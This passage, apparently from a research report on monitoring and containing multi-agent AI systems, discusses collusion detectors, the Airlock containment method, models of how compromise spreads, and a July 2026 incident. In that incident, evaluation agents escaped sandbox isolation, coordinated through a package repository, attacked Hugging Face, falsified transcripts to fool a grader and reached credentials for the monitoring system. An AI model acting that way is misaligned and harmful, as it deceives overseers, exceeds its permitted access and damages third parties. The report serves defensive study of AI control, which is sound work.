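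The researchers identified two other ways that tests overstate a detector's performance. After a committee has voted, a simple rule that flags votes for the colluders' option scores 0.990, but before the vote it detects nothing. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for that option before the vote. The best detector they could build from the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

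The models' internal activity contains some trace of the decision to collude. When agents with identical instructions chose freely whether to collude, a probe separated those that joined from those that refused with a score of 0.73, even with the instruction removed. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 45% of attempts. If 10 discussions in 10,000 were collusive, that would mean 4 or 5 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Probes scored 0.995 on agents that researchers had trained to have a collusive goal, but they may have been detecting some other trace of that training.

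All of these probes need access to the model's internal activity, which a company can provide if it runs downloadable models on its own machines. A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot provide this access, so its supervisor can monitor only messages and actions.

### What remains undefined

There is still no accepted measure of semantic health. The detectors described here score a message, an agent or a group's discussion, and nobody has shown how to combine these scores into one figure for a swarm. An average would be misleading, because if 49 agents score 1 and a compromised one scores 0, the average is still 0.98.

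There is also no standard log format, which the Coalition for Secure AI lists among its open problems. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for software records, has experimental conventions for naming model calls and tool calls. These describe what an agent did but include no agreed terms for its condition. The Agent Status Protocol would supply such terms but deliberately omits what agents say. One of its sample messages reports a suspected injection with a confidence of 0.92, in a field whose meaning each vendor defines. Two detectors can give the same message very different scores, as with Qwen3 and Gemma 4, so a supervisor could not safely compare 0.92 from one vendor with 0.92 from another.

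Security frameworks offer little help with measuring swarm health. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 of them against 193 threats to multi-agent systems on a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. The lowest average, 1.23, was for threats that arise because agents do not behave the same way every time. This variability also makes it hard to define a baseline of normal behaviour.

Few tests examine a whole population. Gosmar and Dahl left collusion and anomalies across agents outside their evaluation, and Mohsin and Rahman used committees of three to eight. The Cooperative AI Foundation is seeking research on detecting unwanted coordination when a supervisor sees only part of the traffic, as it would if agents belonged to several companies. According to the foundation, agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face used exploits that others had posted on a shared message board.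 This made the group more capable, but a detector that scores each agent's messages for hostility does not measure the group's capability.

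## Containing a compromised agent and what it has influenced

By the time a supervisor learns that an agent is compromised, other agents may have read its messages and begun to act on them. Containment therefore means stopping both the agent and everything it has influenced from having further effects.

### What containment has to prevent

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home service in which a planning agent put a wrong entry into a device schedule. An assistant that answers questions and controls a lamp then read the schedule. In a typical run with a late alert, the assistant had already sent 7 wrong lamp commands when the alert came, so containment could prevent only the 13 it would have sent afterward.

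Detection produces the alert, and recovery reverses the first 7 commands and corrects the assistant's memory. Without that repair, the assistant gave no correct answers after a late alert, even when Airlock blocked every further lamp command. Containment is meant to stop the assistant's next harmful command, not to punish the assistant for reading a schedule it was supposed to read.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) counts an effect as having happened once the tool can no longer take it back, such as when it hands an email over for delivery. Khan tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls of six widely used agent frameworks, and none reliably stopped actions already under way. Some paused one action for approval while a parallel action went through. Others reported a task as cancelled, but its action still completed. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass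 through, so that a supervisor doesn't depend on the framework's own controls.

### From slowing one agent to halting them all

The table lists the possible responses from mildest to harshest.

| Response | What it stops | Whether the operator can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Calls above a set rate | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Hold one action | That action, until someone decides | Yes, unless the action has a deadline and misses it |
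| Revoke one permission | One kind of action, such as sending email | Usually, by granting the permission again |
| Quarantine the agent | All its work and contacts, while keeping its memory | Yes, if its memory is intact and its task can wait |
| Kill the agent | The running program | No, though a new copy can start from saved records |
| Halt the swarm | All work, healthy or not | Only if the operator paused the agents instead of killing them |

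Undoing a response restores the agent's ability to act, but it doesn't restore a sale or a repair that the delay cost.

A supervisor needs to enforce even its mildest responses from outside the agent. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether agents obey signals from the systems they use. A request to slow down had no measurable effect. When a signal told agents to stay out, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini always complied, but two other models did so only 55 to 75% of the time.

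A supervisor can hold a single action instead of ending the whole session, which would discard the agent's progress and let an attacker force restarts at will. The system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) freezes a program when it makes a request to the operating system that its authorisation doesn't cover. If a checker approves the request, the program resumes. Otherwise the system kills that program and any others it started, while the agent carries on, sees that its command failed and makes a new plan. But the agent may still have the planted instruction in its context and try again, so by default the system allows ten such interventions before it ends the agent.

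A supervisor can also remove permissions in steps. *SafeHarness* (2026) sorts tools into five risk levels. At the first alarm level, agents lose destructive tools, and at the second they also lose tools that use the network. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a similar rule for any agent that has read untrusted material. The agent may still summarise and classify text, but risky actions require approval or are forbidden, and the agent cannot declare itself clean.

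Quarantine pauses and isolates an agent but keeps it for examination. The Coalition for Secure AI also wants each agent's working environment destroyed as soon as its job ends, so that nothing planted there survives. Automatic clean-up could erase the evidence that quarantine is meant to keep, unless the copy in write-once storage is complete. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) suggests moving the suspect agent into an environment where its tools return realistic answers but have no real effect, so that investigators can watch what it tries to do.

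Wang, Singhal and colleagues, who work or interned at the bank Barclays, argue against sudden shutdown using an example from finance. A trading agent killed halfway through a series of trades may leave the bank exposed to losses that the remaining trades would have offset. They therefore prefer to let an agent finish its current task while blocking new plans, and to kill it only if milder measures fail. Their tests used records written by a language model and measured detection and blocking, so they don't show how much damage the gentler responses avoid.

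The supervisor need not work through the responses in order, since slowing an agent down would only delay an irreversible payment, not prevent it.

### How quickly containment has to work

Suppose a compromised agent's output reaches 4 other agents an hour and misleads 30% of them. The agent then misleads an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 others an hour, or R = 1.2T if it remains active for T hours. The spread dies out if R is below 1, which requires T to be below 1/1.2 of an hour, or 50 minutes.

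The 50 minutes are an average over all cases, and they include the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and enforce the decision. The illustration assumes that:

- every compromised agent keeps reaching new, healthy agents at the same rate
- each of them has the same 30% chance of being misled
- a misled agent starts misleading others immediately
- the agents that spread the fault fastest do not take longer than others to contain
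- containment also stops the messages and files that an agent has left behind
- nobody becomes compromised again after release.

An outbreak can still grow large before it dies out. When R is below 1, one original case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, counting itself. Containment after 25 minutes gives R = 0.5 and an average of 2 cases, while containment after 45 minutes gives R = 0.9 and an average of 10. Reducing contact helps as much as acting faster. If each agent reached only 2 others an hour, the time limit for keeping R below 1 would be 100 minutes. The Coalition proposes fixed limits on how many channels and parallel agents an orchestrator may create, which would reduce contact.

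The 30% figure is invented, and real rates may be higher. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents a half-finished piece of unsafe work and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95% of cases, compared with 0 to 5% on normal tasks. However, the unsafe work appeared as the agent's own earlier steps, which it may follow more readily than another agent's message. The experiment also tested only one handover at a time and did not produce an outbreak.

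*AgentWorm* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation from measured attack rates. With 5 contacts per cycle, success rates of 40% and 84% give 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per cycle. In this model, cleaned agents can be reinfected. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, about 95% of the population stays infected even at the lower success rate. With a cleaning rate of 50%, the same formula gives about 37% infected. Cleaning agents without removing what infected them therefore accomplishes less than the 50-minute illustration suggests.

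An attack can also spread between agents that never exchange messages. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), planted instructions passed from one personal assistant to the next through files the assistants wrote for their users, with help from an outside service the attacker ran. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight steps. A supervisor that tracks only messages would underestimate how many agents a compromised agent can reach.

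*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) shows how the average spread within each group can mislead. In an example with invented numbers, each compromised agent in a well-connected group compromises an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. Each compromised agent in the isolated group compromises an average of 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the connected one. The spread would die out in either group alone, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1, but the groups keep reinfecting each other, so the number of compromised agents eventually grows by about 9% per generation.

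If a and d are the rates within the two groups, both below 1, and b and c are the rates between them, the spread sustains itself when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which exceeds 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. Restricting messages between the groups may therefore end an outbreak that looks harmless within each one.

### How Airlock follows a fault

Airlock responds to an alert by working out which agents the faulty output has reached and blocking only the harmful actions that could follow. It runs on EdgeCitadel, a system that places a trusted control program on every machine. Agents cannot directly access devices or the messaging system, so their messages and actions go through that program.

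**Narrowing permissions.** When an agent delegates a task, the new task gets only permissions that its parent task already has and that an administrator has granted to the receiving agent:

Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(receiving agent) ∩ Scope(parent)

If a parent agent may read the calendar and switch lamps, and the receiving agent may read the calendar and send email, the child task may only read the calendar. This prevents an agent from gaining a permission by delegating to another agent that has it. It doesn't prevent a wrong calendar entry from spreading, because every agent that reads the entry could be acting within its own permissions.

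Each control program logs the messages and files that an agent receives. A central controller combines the logs into a graph in which an arrow from A to B means B received something A produced. Arrows also connect successive turns of a conversation, because an agent may remember what it read earlier.

When an alert identifies a faulty output, the controller marks it as tainted. It then marks every task that used the output after it became faulty, everything those tasks produced, and so on. An agent that read an earlier, correct version stays unmarked. In the workflow tests, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when the alert arrived, so cancelling only the actions already waiting would have missed nearly all of them.

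Airlock's default response, full quarantine, pauses every tainted task, revokes its power to act on the outside world, and holds its files and pending actions. Only the pause is reversible. Because the revocations are permanent, an operator who quarantines a healthy task by mistake would presumably have to restart it with new permissions.

**The minimum-cost cut.** The alternative response blocks only the routes from tainted agents to "protected" actions, the ones an operator has decided must never rest on tainted data. Each available switch a, such as holding a message or revoking a permission, has a cost c(a), an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. Airlock looks for the set C of switches that minimises

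Σ c(a), over all a in C,

while leaving no route from a tainted agent to a protected action. It counts a switch only if there is time to use it. If d is the earliest moment at which a message could arrive or an action could happen, the switch must satisfy

now + 50 ms + L < d

where the 50 milliseconds allow for planning and L is the expected time for the command to take effect, normally 400 milliseconds.

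### A cut worked through

Suppose agent A, handling an outage, has wrongly blamed a healthy server. A is about to tell B, which prepares repairs, and C, which checks documentation. Both report to D, which can restart servers. A fifth agent, E, is working on a different outage. Restarting a server is the protected action, and A's mistake can reach D through B or through C. The costs below are invented.

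| Switch | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hold A's message to B | 1 |
| Hold A's message to C | 4 |
| Hold B's report to D | 3 |
| Hold C's report to D | 2 |
| Revoke D's permission to restart servers | 6 |
| Pause A, which is also answering engineers' questions | 8 |

The minimum cut holds A's message to B and C's report to D, with a total weight of 3. Holding both of A's messages or both reports would have a total weight of 5. C can still read the wrong diagnosis and continue checking documents, but its conclusions cannot reach D. E is on neither route and keeps working.

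Suppose A's message will reach B in 200 milliseconds. Holding the message takes up to 450 milliseconds, so it would come too late, as would pausing A. Airlock has to block that route further along by holding B's report. The minimum cut is now both reports, with a total weight of 5. A method that ignored deadlines would still choose the cut with a total weight of 3, and the wrong diagnosis would reach D.

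The answer is valid only for the connections that exist when Airlock computes it. While the commands are on their way, C might read the diagnosis and start a new agent that also reports to D. Airlock therefore enforces the cut in two stages, which Zhan and colleagues call "fence-then-prune":

1. It applies the cut and labels every agent that the fault could still reach, so that new messages and actions from those agents wait. If the cut may come too late, it also temporarily freezes everything leaving the tainted agents.
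2. It waits until every machine has confirmed its commands and the controller has read each machine's log up to that confirmation. It then recalculates the cut and releases the temporary holds it no longer needs, after checking that each release opens no route to a protected action.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted protected action can happen after the confirmations are complete. Tainted actions can still get through before then. In a simplified model of the protocol, they got through in 31 of 400 runs when the researchers omitted labels from part of the area the fault could reach, and in none when they used the full procedure.

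Finding the minimum cut can be very slow, because one switch may block many unrelated connections. Airlock's switches usually avoid this problem because they nest. For example, pausing an agent blocks everything that revoking one of its permissions would block. When the switches nest, a standard network-flow calculation finds the exact answer in about 0.03 milliseconds.

### What the tests found

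The main comparison used groups of seven scripted agents working across three sites. A run was "clean" if no tainted action reached a protected destination after the alert. "Work kept" was the share of threatened but healthy work that finished without anyone redoing it.

| Response | Clean runs, of 54 | Median work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output at its source | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future outgoing connections, as G-Safeguard does | 12 | 100% |
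| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task planned downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected kinds of action | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum-cost cut | 54 | 100% |

Stopping only the source agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. The broad responses succeeded, but they also stopped a lot of healthy work.

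The gap between Airlock's two responses is less certain than it looks from the medians. In 48 matched pairs, the cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.185). The cut did clearly better when tainted agents constantly took undeclared actions and started new tasks. In ten such runs, it kept all of the work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

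The exact optimisation seems to matter less than the tracing. A simpler method, which repeatedly chose the switch that caused the least disruption per blocked connection, also let no tainted action through in any of 54 runs and kept a median of 100% of the work. Another method, which held tainted files and actions without pausing any agent, also let none through and kept 94%. Deadlines made a difference only under heavy delay. When commands took an extra 4 seconds, the version without deadlines let a tainted action through in one of 12 runs, and the full version did so in none.

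Zhan and colleagues also tried the controls built into A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, and LangGraph, a framework that runs agents as connected steps.

| Control | Clean runs | Median work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, block its output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
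| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum-cost cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

LangGraph's checkpoint control eventually finished the healthy work, but only by repeating much of it, including 25 actions on the outside world. Repetition is harmless for a lamp command but not for a payment. LangGraph can also block a step and then resume the run, but this was clean in only 6 of 18 runs.

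These workers followed scripts, so Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests with language models controlling real lamps. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, in which the researchers had corrupted a booking. In every run with a fault, the model that read the false booking accepted it. Without containment, agents using Qwen took 60 wrong protected actions after the alert, and agents using the other models took 75 in 20 runs. With either version of Airlock, agents took none. None of the 704 lamp commands that Airlock held changed a lamp, according to the smart-home system's own history.

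When the fault began with the main planning agent, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. The minimum-cost cut let the assistant answer five correctly, missing only the one about the corrupted room. When the fault affected a single room, the other rooms received all their scheduled lamp commands. The affected room received an average of 1.8 instead of 10, because Airlock blocked the wrong settings but did not replace them.

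The cut also depends heavily on which actions the operator protects. In the service with the faulty lamp schedule, nobody had marked replies to users as protected. After a late alert, the cut blocked every tainted lamp command but let the assistant send about 33 tainted answers per run, while full quarantine let none through. An operator who overlooked the harm a wrong answer can do would think the cut had succeeded.

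In the main tests, Airlock typically reached its confirmed state 0.18 seconds after the alert, which is negligible compared with the 50 minutes in the illustration of spread. Nearly all the available time would go into noticing the fault and deciding that the alert is credible.

### What Airlock assumes

In most of the tests, Zhan and colleagues told Airlock exactly which output was faulty. A real alert may report only a symptom, such as a wrong lamp command, whose cause lies several agents back. When the researchers gave Airlock only a symptom and let it start from its best guess at the source, the minimum-cost cut was clean in 9 of 12 runs. The cut failed when the true source had also misled agents on another branch.

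Every message and action must also pass through the control programs, but default settings can leave a way around them. Wu and colleagues used the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, to start two containers that were supposed to be separate. The second container could read data served by the first over a shared network until the researchers switched off the second container's network access. Airlock would have no record of such an exchange and could not trace a fault across it.

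The guarantee excludes agents that adapt to Airlock. An agent may declare which of its inputs it used, and the control program then records only those, so a hostile agent could omit a tainted input. It could also send its output to as many other agents as possible before being caught, so that full quarantine would pause them all. Recording every input regardless of what agents declare would prevent the first attack but make the second more effective. Airlock's central controller also falls behind in larger swarms.

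### When the contained agent is innocent

A taint mark records exposure, which often has no effect. In a case study with three commercial coding agents, an outdated document reached a reviewer three times, and Airlock then marked 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted. When an agent opened a tainted document to repair it, the repair counted as further exposure, so someone has to be able to declare the repaired document clean. The controller recalculated its cut 23 times.

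Cautious wording can also cause false alerts. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports a checker that wrongly halted 4 of 250 harmless runs, or 1.6%. All four plans contained careful phrases such as "verify user permission before proceeding", which the checker treated as a sign of danger. At that rate, a swarm running 1,000 harmless tasks a day would lose about 16. It would lose more if the supervisor also quarantined every agent that had read the halted agents' output.

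One apparent solution is to act only on evidence that an innocent agent would never produce. Security teams plant fake passwords and keys for this purpose because they expect only an intruder to use them. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this idea on language-model agents, using a records service with a debug page that leaked a working key. A hostile agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak in place. It stole them in none of the 20 sessions with the page removed, and in none of the 20 with a fake key in place of the real one. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than removing the page did, but it also identified the hostile agent in 19 of 20 sessions, when the agent used the key and the gateway revoked its access.

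Ghifiardi then ran groups of agents against the same service in November 2026. In one run, three of five hostile agents used the fake key and lost their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service offered the bait. Most of that time passed before the agents tried the key, because their access was revoked as soon as they used it. The gateway refused their 58 later requests, and the other agents kept their access. The legitimate agent in that run saw the bait but did not use it.

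In a separate run with a smaller model, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debug page, used the key it found there instead and lost its access. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, and both models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. But the case shows that an agent with no hostile purpose can take the bait, because it may try whatever seems likely to finish its job, including a stray key.

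The gateway restored access after 15 minutes, which limited the harm from the mistake. An attacker would also regain access then, so a temporary block is useful only if someone investigates before it ends or the system renews it on fresh evidence. *AgentForesight* (2026), which describes a model that watches for failures as agents work, likewise recommends a graded response and warns against using the model's alarms as a kill switch.

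A simple calculation shows how much confidence each response requires. Let p be the probability that an alert is correct, H the harm that containment would prevent if it is, and W the cost of containing an innocent agent. Containment is worthwhile on average when

pH > (1 − p)W

In the earlier estimate, a check of tool records left 7 or 8 true alerts for every 11 false ones. At that ratio, quarantine would be worthwhile if the harm prevented by a correct quarantine were more than about 1.5 times the harm done by a mistaken one. For the raw alerts from Gemma 4, of which fewer than one in a hundred were real, the harm prevented would have to be more than 130 times as great as the harm done. A supervisor can act on such weak alerts only if a mistake does very little harm, as when the supervisor holds one payment for a minute while it looks for better evidence.

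W also depends on what the agent is doing. It is small for an agent that sorts documents and large for the on-call agent during an outage. An attacker who knows what triggers false alerts could exploit this by planting suspicious-looking text where a healthy agent will repeat it, to make the supervisor shut that agent down.

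## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. No supervisor of the kind the Coalition proposes was watching them, but OpenAI had security monitoring, received several warnings and at one point erased the agents' messages. The incident therefore tests some of the ideas behind the proposal outside the laboratory.

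OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent must exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all of them could install software through Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted. Many tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

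Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used Artifactory as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

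### The sequence of events

The table combines OpenAI's list of events with the findings of Wijk and colleagues. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and an OpenAI team notices both the message board and the internet access |
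| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity brings Artifactory down; staff discover the intrusion and rebuild the service, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet at 00:06 and have a new message channel by 16:01 |
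| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and first run commands on one at 16:07 |
| 12 July | At about 01:30, many of the agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
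| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the evaluations at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

### Why the warnings did not stop the agents

OpenAI had three warnings before the breach: the team's observation in late May, the alert on 27 June and the outage on 4 July. The June alert concerned a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections. Staff found the cause and identified the message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One possible reason is that probing a network looks normal for an agent whose task is hacking.

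According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They dealt with a compromised server by revoking credentials, blocking the known route to administrator access and rebuilding the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

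Staff already had the relevant fact on 27 June, so better detection would not have helped. A fixed rule such as "Pause the run if isolated agents exchange messages" might have helped, because it requires no judgment about what the agents intend, and the evidence that day would have triggered it. But somebody would have had to write the rule before the problem arose. OpenAI has since adopted a default of this kind, under which responders must pause the activity behind an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

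OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning its models write while they work. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations.

Hugging Face detected the attack independently. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security telemetry, and a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face locked the agents out about two days after they first extracted secrets. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

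The agents' motive remained unclear for longer. In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had wanted solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, so they looked for a way to fool it. A supervisor that had to establish intent before acting would have had to wait, because investigators were still refining their account of the motive weeks later.

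### Signals in the population

A monitor watching one agent at a time could have detected much of this. Agents used other people's credentials, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, run later on some of the agents' records, flagged many dangerous actions. The incident therefore doesn't show that only a population-level supervisor could have noticed something was wrong, though one would have been more useful for seeing how large and organised the activity was.

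The simplest population-level signal was traffic. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Counting the supposedly independent agents that wrote to the same place would have revealed this without analyzing the messages. Later, the agents' aims converged, although they had started with many different tasks. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours.

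Other signals are harder to interpret. Some agents deliberately risked their own runs to gather information for the rest, which could look like an ordinary crash in a single agent's record. One evening, seven agents stopped within five minutes, while no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. Agents had been running risky experiments on themselves shortly before, but Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that these caused the stops. By contrast, they think an external process probably killed the many agents that stopped together on 12 July.

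The agents also had coordinators. One sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Stopping it would have disrupted several projects, but probably not the attack, which other agents led.

None of the agents warned a human, and Wijk and colleagues' search found only three to six that considered it. Some agents refused to join the attack, but this helps a supervisor only if it can see the refusals.

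The message board also made it hard to trace how agents influenced one another because, as Zhan and colleagues note, such boards do not record which agent's output affected which other agent. Wijk and colleagues later reconstructed some of these links by matching messages to transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning and actions. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action that produced 93 and the likely author of six more. A supervisor would need such links while the agents were still working.

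### Why erasing the messages was not enough

The rebuild closed the known routes out of the sandboxes, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. It also erased the messages, which OpenAI says was a side effect and not an attempt to contain the agents. The earliest agents in the transcripts started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and a new channel was working 19 hours later.

The rebuild had left the impossible tasks, the shared repository and the model itself in place. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk in which OpenAI said that training of the persistent model began on 11 June. During training, the model had access to Artifactory and could benefit from messages earlier models had left. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for collaborating through improvised channels, so erasing the messages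 could not remove a habit the model had already learned.

The way the new channels appeared supports this explanation. The agent that founded the main board on the evening of 8 July did not know that other agents had started a different one hours earlier. If agents running on the same model can each invent a message board, closing one board does little to prevent agents from starting another.

Agents can also restart an attack using files that earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different model, found key material that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory. They used it to regain administrator access a week after most of the agents that had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face had stopped. To contain the swarm, OpenAI had to deal with the agents, their files and the conditions that had led them to collaborate. It stopped the evaluations,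 disabled 311 repositories used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and locked away the research model.

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluations. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of the machines that hosted Artifactory. The secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials, but a supervisor is not out-of-band if the agents it watches can reach its credentials.

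### Falsified transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found false tool results, which the recorded commands had not produced, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The agents were developing a way to make cheating look legitimate to the automatic grader, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably higher, because the search software missed some cases and subtler falsifications would be harder to find.

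OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is consistent with the other finding if those logs were separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but it does not say whether they were.

An agent's transcript can therefore be wrong about what the agent did, even when the agent did not write it. If an agent controls the machine that reports the result of each action, it can control the report. A supervisor should also collect telemetry where actions arrive, such as at the gateway, the repository or the outside service, and compare it with the transcript. Any mismatch would be a reason to investigate, whichever record proved correct.

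The agents showed little interest in falsifying their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the grader to read it. Their reasoning was therefore good evidence in this case, but it may become less reliable if agents learn that a monitor reads it.

### Whether later monitoring would have caught the attack

OpenAI states that the reasoning monitors it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the breach, based on running them over old records. This is the company's assessment of its own monitoring. Wijk and colleagues did not check it because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of their work.

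The claimed timing is plausible. About 60 hours passed between the first message on 8 July and the extraction of secrets on 11 July, so the monitors could have taken a day and a half to react and still met the claim. But OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so success on the same incident is weak evidence of how well they would detect a new one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and when attacks are rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

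An alert also has to lead to action, and the 27 June alert did not stop the run. The new 30-minute rule addresses that failure, but it is impossible to tell from records that predate the rule whether people would follow it.

A better test would fix the monitor's settings in advance and have outsiders prepare incidents that its developers had not seen. They would mix these with many more ordinary runs and measure missed attacks, false alarms and the time until someone stopped the agents. The test should include some agents that have been told a monitor reads their reasoning, and responders should not know which alerts are part of the test.

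### Limits of the evidence

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Their findings therefore cover neither the origin of the behaviour in training nor the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They also write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions.

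The investigators' first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they learned of the successful falsifications only after OpenAI provided a larger set. The final set covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the main board but lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. These agents overlooked data and invented differences between datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues could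 not rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so these errors support the earlier concern about a supervisor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches. They do not prove that the shared model was the cause, since no other model did the same analysis.

The incident shows that agents their operator meant to isolate can organise themselves, and that people who receive a correct warning can fail to act on it. One incident cannot show how often either happens, and the conditions were unusual: a very persistent model, a hacking task, impossible problems and reduced safeguards. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

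The incident also cannot show that an out-of-band supervisor would have prevented the attack. A supervisor that could see the repository's traffic and had authority to pause the run might have stopped the attack on 27 June, but the staff on call that day could have done so too. Testing whether a supervisor does better would require running the same evaluation repeatedly, with and without one, on a sealed copy of the network.

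## One supervisor or many

Staff at OpenAI found the agents' message board a week before the outage in July 2026, but during the outage the leaders in charge did not know about it or did not understand its significance. A supervisor built from several parts can fail in the same way if one part records a problem and another has the power to stop it. A single supervisor avoids this failure, but too much traffic can overload it, and an attacker who takes it over controls all oversight.

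### Observing, deciding and acting

A designer can centralize or distribute each of a supervisor's functions (observing, deciding and acting) independently. Observing is centralized if all the telemetry reaches one place, even if many machines record it. Deciding is centralized if one component chooses the response, and acting is centralized if one component carries it out.

| Design | Observing | Deciding | Acting |
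|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Central: one hub combines the telemetry | Partly local, otherwise unspecified | Distributed: identity system, sandboxes and chat platform |
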